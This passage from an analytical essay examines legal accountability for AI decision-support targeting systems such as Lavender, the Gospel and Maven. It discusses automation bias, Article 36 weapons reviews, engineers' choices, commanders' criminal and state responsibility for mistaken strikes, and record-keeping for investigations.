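Research on chatbots has produced similar findings. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers. The users relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

Greipl describes a case in which extra time might not help. A system that looks for threats by analysing how people walk could flag a civilian with a disability because its training data did not include people who move that way or use assistive devices. If the officer also finds the person's movements suspicious, the officer will take the machine's mistake as confirmation. Greipl concludes that rules requiring extra time or critical engagement with the output may help but are unlikely to be enough, and that safeguards should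 cover a system's whole life, from the choice to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

Greipl also argues that neither people nor software can be neutral, since developers build their own assumptions into a system and the system then influences its users. Yet lawyers tend to imagine a decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the technology, and AI companies promise much the same qualities in their products. If the law required only neutrality, better software would leave people with less and less to do. Despite this criticism, Greipl expects AI to be able to improve military decisions, for example by helping people manage their emotions under extreme stress.

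### Approval as evidence

*Algorithmic Friction and the Illusion of Positive Control*, a late 2026 post on Articles of War, reaches a version of the critics' conclusion that does not depend on the disputed facts about Gaza. It states that human approval "records authorization" but does not by itself establish that the commander understood the recommendation, although the commander may have understood it fully.

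Mimran and colleagues could accept this without giving up their main point, because requiring commanders to authorise every target still establishes who made the decision. To show that the decision was also careful, a military would need further records, such as which intelligence the analyst opened, what evidence pointed the other way and why the commander found it unconvincing. With such records, an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds after a colleague's thorough investigation could also prove that the investigation took place.

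### Two American cases from 2026

Two recent American episodes outside Gaza also bear on automation bias, although no Articles of War post since the summer names either in its title. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. An American strike on the first day destroyed a primary school in Minab, and many people suspected AI. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not communicate with each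 other, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The strike is better evidence of poor data management than of automation bias.

The second case fits the critics' argument more closely. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026, describes a false report that spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made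 the claim look like conventional analysis. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials halted the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the case involved a planned boarding rather than an air strike. Even so, officials caught the error by going back to the raw intelligence, which Abraham's sources said officers reviewing Lavender's targets were not required to do.

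## Responsibility for errors: legal review, engineers and commanders

When an officer approves a mistaken strike, earlier decisions by other people may have made the mistake likely. Engineers chose the training data, and someone judged the system accurate enough to use. Legal review, a procedure under the law of armed conflict, is meant to catch some of these problems before a new system is used in combat.

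### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Gospel does not injure anyone by itself, so the duty covers it only if it counts as a "means" or "method". In their Articles of War post, Mimran and colleagues argue that it is a means of warfare. They include in that category systems that facilitate military operations, such as surveillance systems that can collect information about potential targets. On this reading, the Gospel needs a legal review even though it is neither a weapon nor a decision-making system.

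Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches the same result by asking whether equipment has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy meet this test because they help people find enemy forces and buildings to attack, while software that helps a ship navigate does not. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes a continuing debate over whether the duty to conduct a legal review covers decision-support systems at all. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

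Israel is outside the protocol, so Article 36 binds it only if the rule is also customary law, which Mimran and colleagues consider doubtful. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Of the states outside the protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to do so. The United States has expressly said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary. Israel said in 2016 that legal reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not accept a legal duty to conduct them. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider the duty arguably customary but leave the detailed argument to others.

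Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, to which Israel is a party, may be another legal basis for review. It requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and Buchan argues that a state cannot meet this requirement without checking new systems before it fields them. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which applies from the first study of a system and covers every branch of international law that binds the state. Mimran and colleagues also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which has suggested in a non-binding comment that protecting the right to life calls for similar reviews.

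Israel endorses legal reviews of new weapons, so the practical questions are whether its lawyers reviewed these systems and what conditions they set. Outsiders can rarely find out, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

Even a thorough legal review might not have prevented the conduct that Abraham's sources described. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass one and that the problem lies more in how the military used them. A reviewer assesses a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and a tool that retrieves intelligence about a suspect has many lawful uses.

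Buchan argues that reviewers can attach conditions to their approval. For Where's Daddy, Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were present or using a less destructive weapon. A similar condition for Lavender could forbid any strike until an analyst had examined the raw intelligence. Whether a use counts as misuse also depends on what the army planned. If commanders intended from the start to approve names after 20-second checks, that was the expected use, and the review should have covered it.

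Reviewers may also face a system that performs well in tests although nobody can explain why. Buchan warns that such a system's compliance may be "more luck than judgement". For example, it might have learned to associate fighters with a habit of phone use that is common among civilians in the next district.

### Software that changes after approval

*The Weapon Passed Legal Review, Then the Software Changed*, a 2026 post on Articles of War, begins, "Every legal opinion rests on a statement of facts." Under US Army rules, the office requesting a weapon's review describes the system, its intended use and its expected effects. A software update can make that description wrong.

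Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks would. Assaad and Dorsey think systems that keep learning may need continuous or repeated reviews. They also warn of "intention creep", in which a system's use changes more than its software does. Their example is the American Project Maven, which began as a video analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting.

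Lavender's threshold would be a hard case for Buchan's rule, because an officer can lower the score needed to put someone on the list without rewriting the software. The list may then contain a much larger share of civilians. A large reduction in the score should count as a material change, since the accuracy that the reviewer approved no longer holds.

Frequent reviews also take time that armies may not have. Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors fail to recognise them. The other side may need to update its software within hours. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also change after their first review, as a guide to when a learning system needs another review.

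Another 2026 post on Articles of War, *How Should Military AI Be Evaluated Under IHL?*, lists target verification among the tasks that AI decision-support systems now assist. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June, says testing has not kept up with this expansion and warns that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground.

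Kwik gives a hypothetical example of an error that testing could miss. Officers consult a chatbot about possible targets, and it performs reliably in trials. In combat they word their questions more urgently, which leads the chatbot to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. Kwik recommends that militaries collect such findings and repeat their reviews in light of them, but presents this as best practice rather than a binding rule.

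### The engineers' decisions

Klonowska's June 2024 post on Articles of War criticised legal experts for largely ignoring the people who build these systems. Engineers choose the model and the training data, including whose records are labelled "Hamas operative". They may also decide whether 90 percent accuracy in testing is good enough for targeting. These technical choices affect whom the army attacks. If the software is updated during a war, engineers probably keep making them throughout the fighting.

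Klonowska gives several reasons why engineers remain invisible. The law assigns most duties in combat to soldiers and commanders, so lawyers look at them first. Militaries keep the work of their engineers and contractors confidential. Calling a system a "black box" also hides the people who made it, and the system is opaque partly because nobody expects engineers to record and explain their choices.

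If the army approved Lavender's lists after its own sample check, as Abraham's sources said, accepting a ten percent error rate was a military decision, even if engineers had produced the system and its scores. An investigator would therefore need to know who set each label and threshold, and who had the authority to reject them.

Voluntary limits set by AI companies offer little help here. Dorsey (2026) and a former OpenAI team lead argue in *Testing the Limits* that these "red lines" set a remarkably low bar. They focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons and divert attention from tools that help select and validate targets.

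### One mistaken strike

Suppose that Lavender flags a man, a commander approves a strike on him, and he turns out to have been a civilian. Perhaps nobody had warned the commander about errors, and the file appeared to have passed the usual checks. Or perhaps the commander knew that about ten percent of the people on the list did not belong to an armed group, and approved the strike without asking for a further check. The law assesses the responsibility of the state, the commander and the commander's superiors separately.

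A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any individual has committed a crime. But the man's death does not by itself prove that the state broke the law, because the duty to verify requires only what was feasible. A commander who was not warned about the error rate may have done everything that duty required. The state could still be responsible if its engineers knew the rate and nobody told commanders, since telling them would have been an easy precaution. If proper testing had revealed nothing and nobody could have foreseen the error, the death would be what Kwik calls a genuine accident.

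Once the commander knows the error rate, the state can no longer plead ignorance. It would have to show that another check was not feasible, which is hard if the target was a suspected junior militant at home and the army had no need to strike that night. Kwik argues that the spirit of the law requires armies to take all feasible steps to prevent a harm from recurring once the risk becomes knowable.

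A state would also need to find a court that can hear the claim. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide, in a case brought by The Gambia. It was the court's first such finding against any state, as Articles of War reported. The Gambia relied on a clause in the Genocide Convention that lets states bring disputes to the court. The Geneva Conventions have no such clause, so a state complaining of careless targeting would need some other basis for jurisdiction.

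The commander's own guilt depends on intent and knowledge. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The unwarned commander meant to kill this man but believed he was a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on a faulty recommendation was a reasonable mistake of fact. The statute may be more lenient, because Article 32 excuses a mistake that removes the required intent or knowledge, and an honest belief that the man was a fighter could do so even if the commander had been careless.

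The warning may not change the result for a single strike. If the ten percent error rate applies to this man, the commander knows there is a one in ten chance that he is not a member, which is different from knowing that he is a civilian. But a commander who approves 1,000 such strikes without further checks can expect about 100 of them to target non-members. It is unclear whether a court would treat near-certainty that some of the targets are not members as knowledge about each victim.

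A lower standard of fault would make the warning much more damaging to the commander. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. Under that standard, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew of a serious risk to civilians and chose to ignore it.

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, so here it applies to a general above the commander who approved the strike. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the general can be liable if he should have known about the crimes, even if he did not. In the version without a warning, the commander has committed no crime, so the general is not liable under this doctrine. In the version with the warning, the general's knowledge of the error rate and tolerance of poor checks would be important evidence.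 But the prosecution would still have to prove that the commander's approval was itself a crime, because the lower "should have known" standard applies only to the general.

Scharf and Bazzy want to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to test and supervise the software much as they train and supervise soldiers, and developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too. This would give all of them a reason to look for errors. But Scharf and Bazzy also accept that software has no intent, and a subordinate without intent cannot commit the crime for which the commander would answer.

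They also propose punishing, as accessories, people who knowingly rely on a system in ways that make unlawful attacks more likely. They draw on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the court convicted in 2014 of knowingly contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro. The comparison is weak because Katanga helped a group with a criminal purpose, which officers lack if they sincerely believe they are attacking fighters, even if their checks are poor.

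Some scholars favour strict liability, which would punish people for an unlawful result without proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy do not go that far, and note that international criminal law has traditionally treated moral fault as essential for serious crimes. Their own proposals would probably require judges to depart from the usual reading of the statute, since they acknowledge that courts typically consider recklessness insufficient for many international crimes. For now, a careless approval is more likely to lead to state responsibility or military discipline than to a war crimes conviction.

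### Investigation and disclosure

Investigators of a mistaken strike need to know why the man was on the list. Mimran and colleagues warn that systems unable to explain their outputs are likely to affect the duty to investigate alleged violations. An analyst can say which report seemed persuasive and why, but a machine-learning score may combine many weak signals, none of which explains the result on its own.

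Missing records are a separate problem that armies can do more about. Scharf and Bazzy note that if the software has changed since the strike, forensic experts may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time. An army could save the version in use, the data about the man, his score and the threshold. Investigators could then rerun the case and change one piece of data at a time to see what affected the score, even if no engineer could explain the whole model. They would also need to know what intelligence the analyst had opened, because the saved software would not show whether anyone had checked its output.

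*Algorithmic Amnesia and the Architecture of Post-Strike Accountability*, a late 2026 post on Articles of War, covers this stage. It is in the same series as the "Algorithmic Friction" post on human approval, and both come from the author's research as a National Defense Scholar.

Better records would not guarantee that anyone used them. Mimran and colleagues describe accountability for battlefield mistakes as "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015, one killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and in 2021, the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". This history weakens the claim that AI created the accountability problem,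 but gives little reason to trust armies to investigate AI errors privately.

In their post on Articles of War, Shehabi and Lubin call for greater transparency as the first step. They quote the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who wants militaries to explain why they use predictive algorithms, how they will keep that use lawful, and what the drawbacks are. Israel attended a 2023 international summit on responsible military AI, but it had not endorsed the political declaration that the United States presented there when Shehabi and Lubin wrote in January 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but its guidelines include making military AI systems auditable. Shehabi and Lubin also criticise the United States for providing intelligence to support Israeli targeting while saying little about its role.

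The lack of public data also makes strong claims about harm hard to check. Scharf and Bazzy attribute roughly 25,000 deaths in Gaza to strikes on targets that AI systems identified, but no public record separates those strikes from others.

Militaries have good reasons to keep some details secret. If an army published the signals that raise a person's score, fighters could change their behaviour to avoid them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for general information about procedures. Buchan notes that Australia has published a guide to its legal reviews and that France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs. An overall error rate or a typical review time would reveal little about intelligence sources, and either would help outsiders test the Israeli military's claim that analysts examine each target independently.
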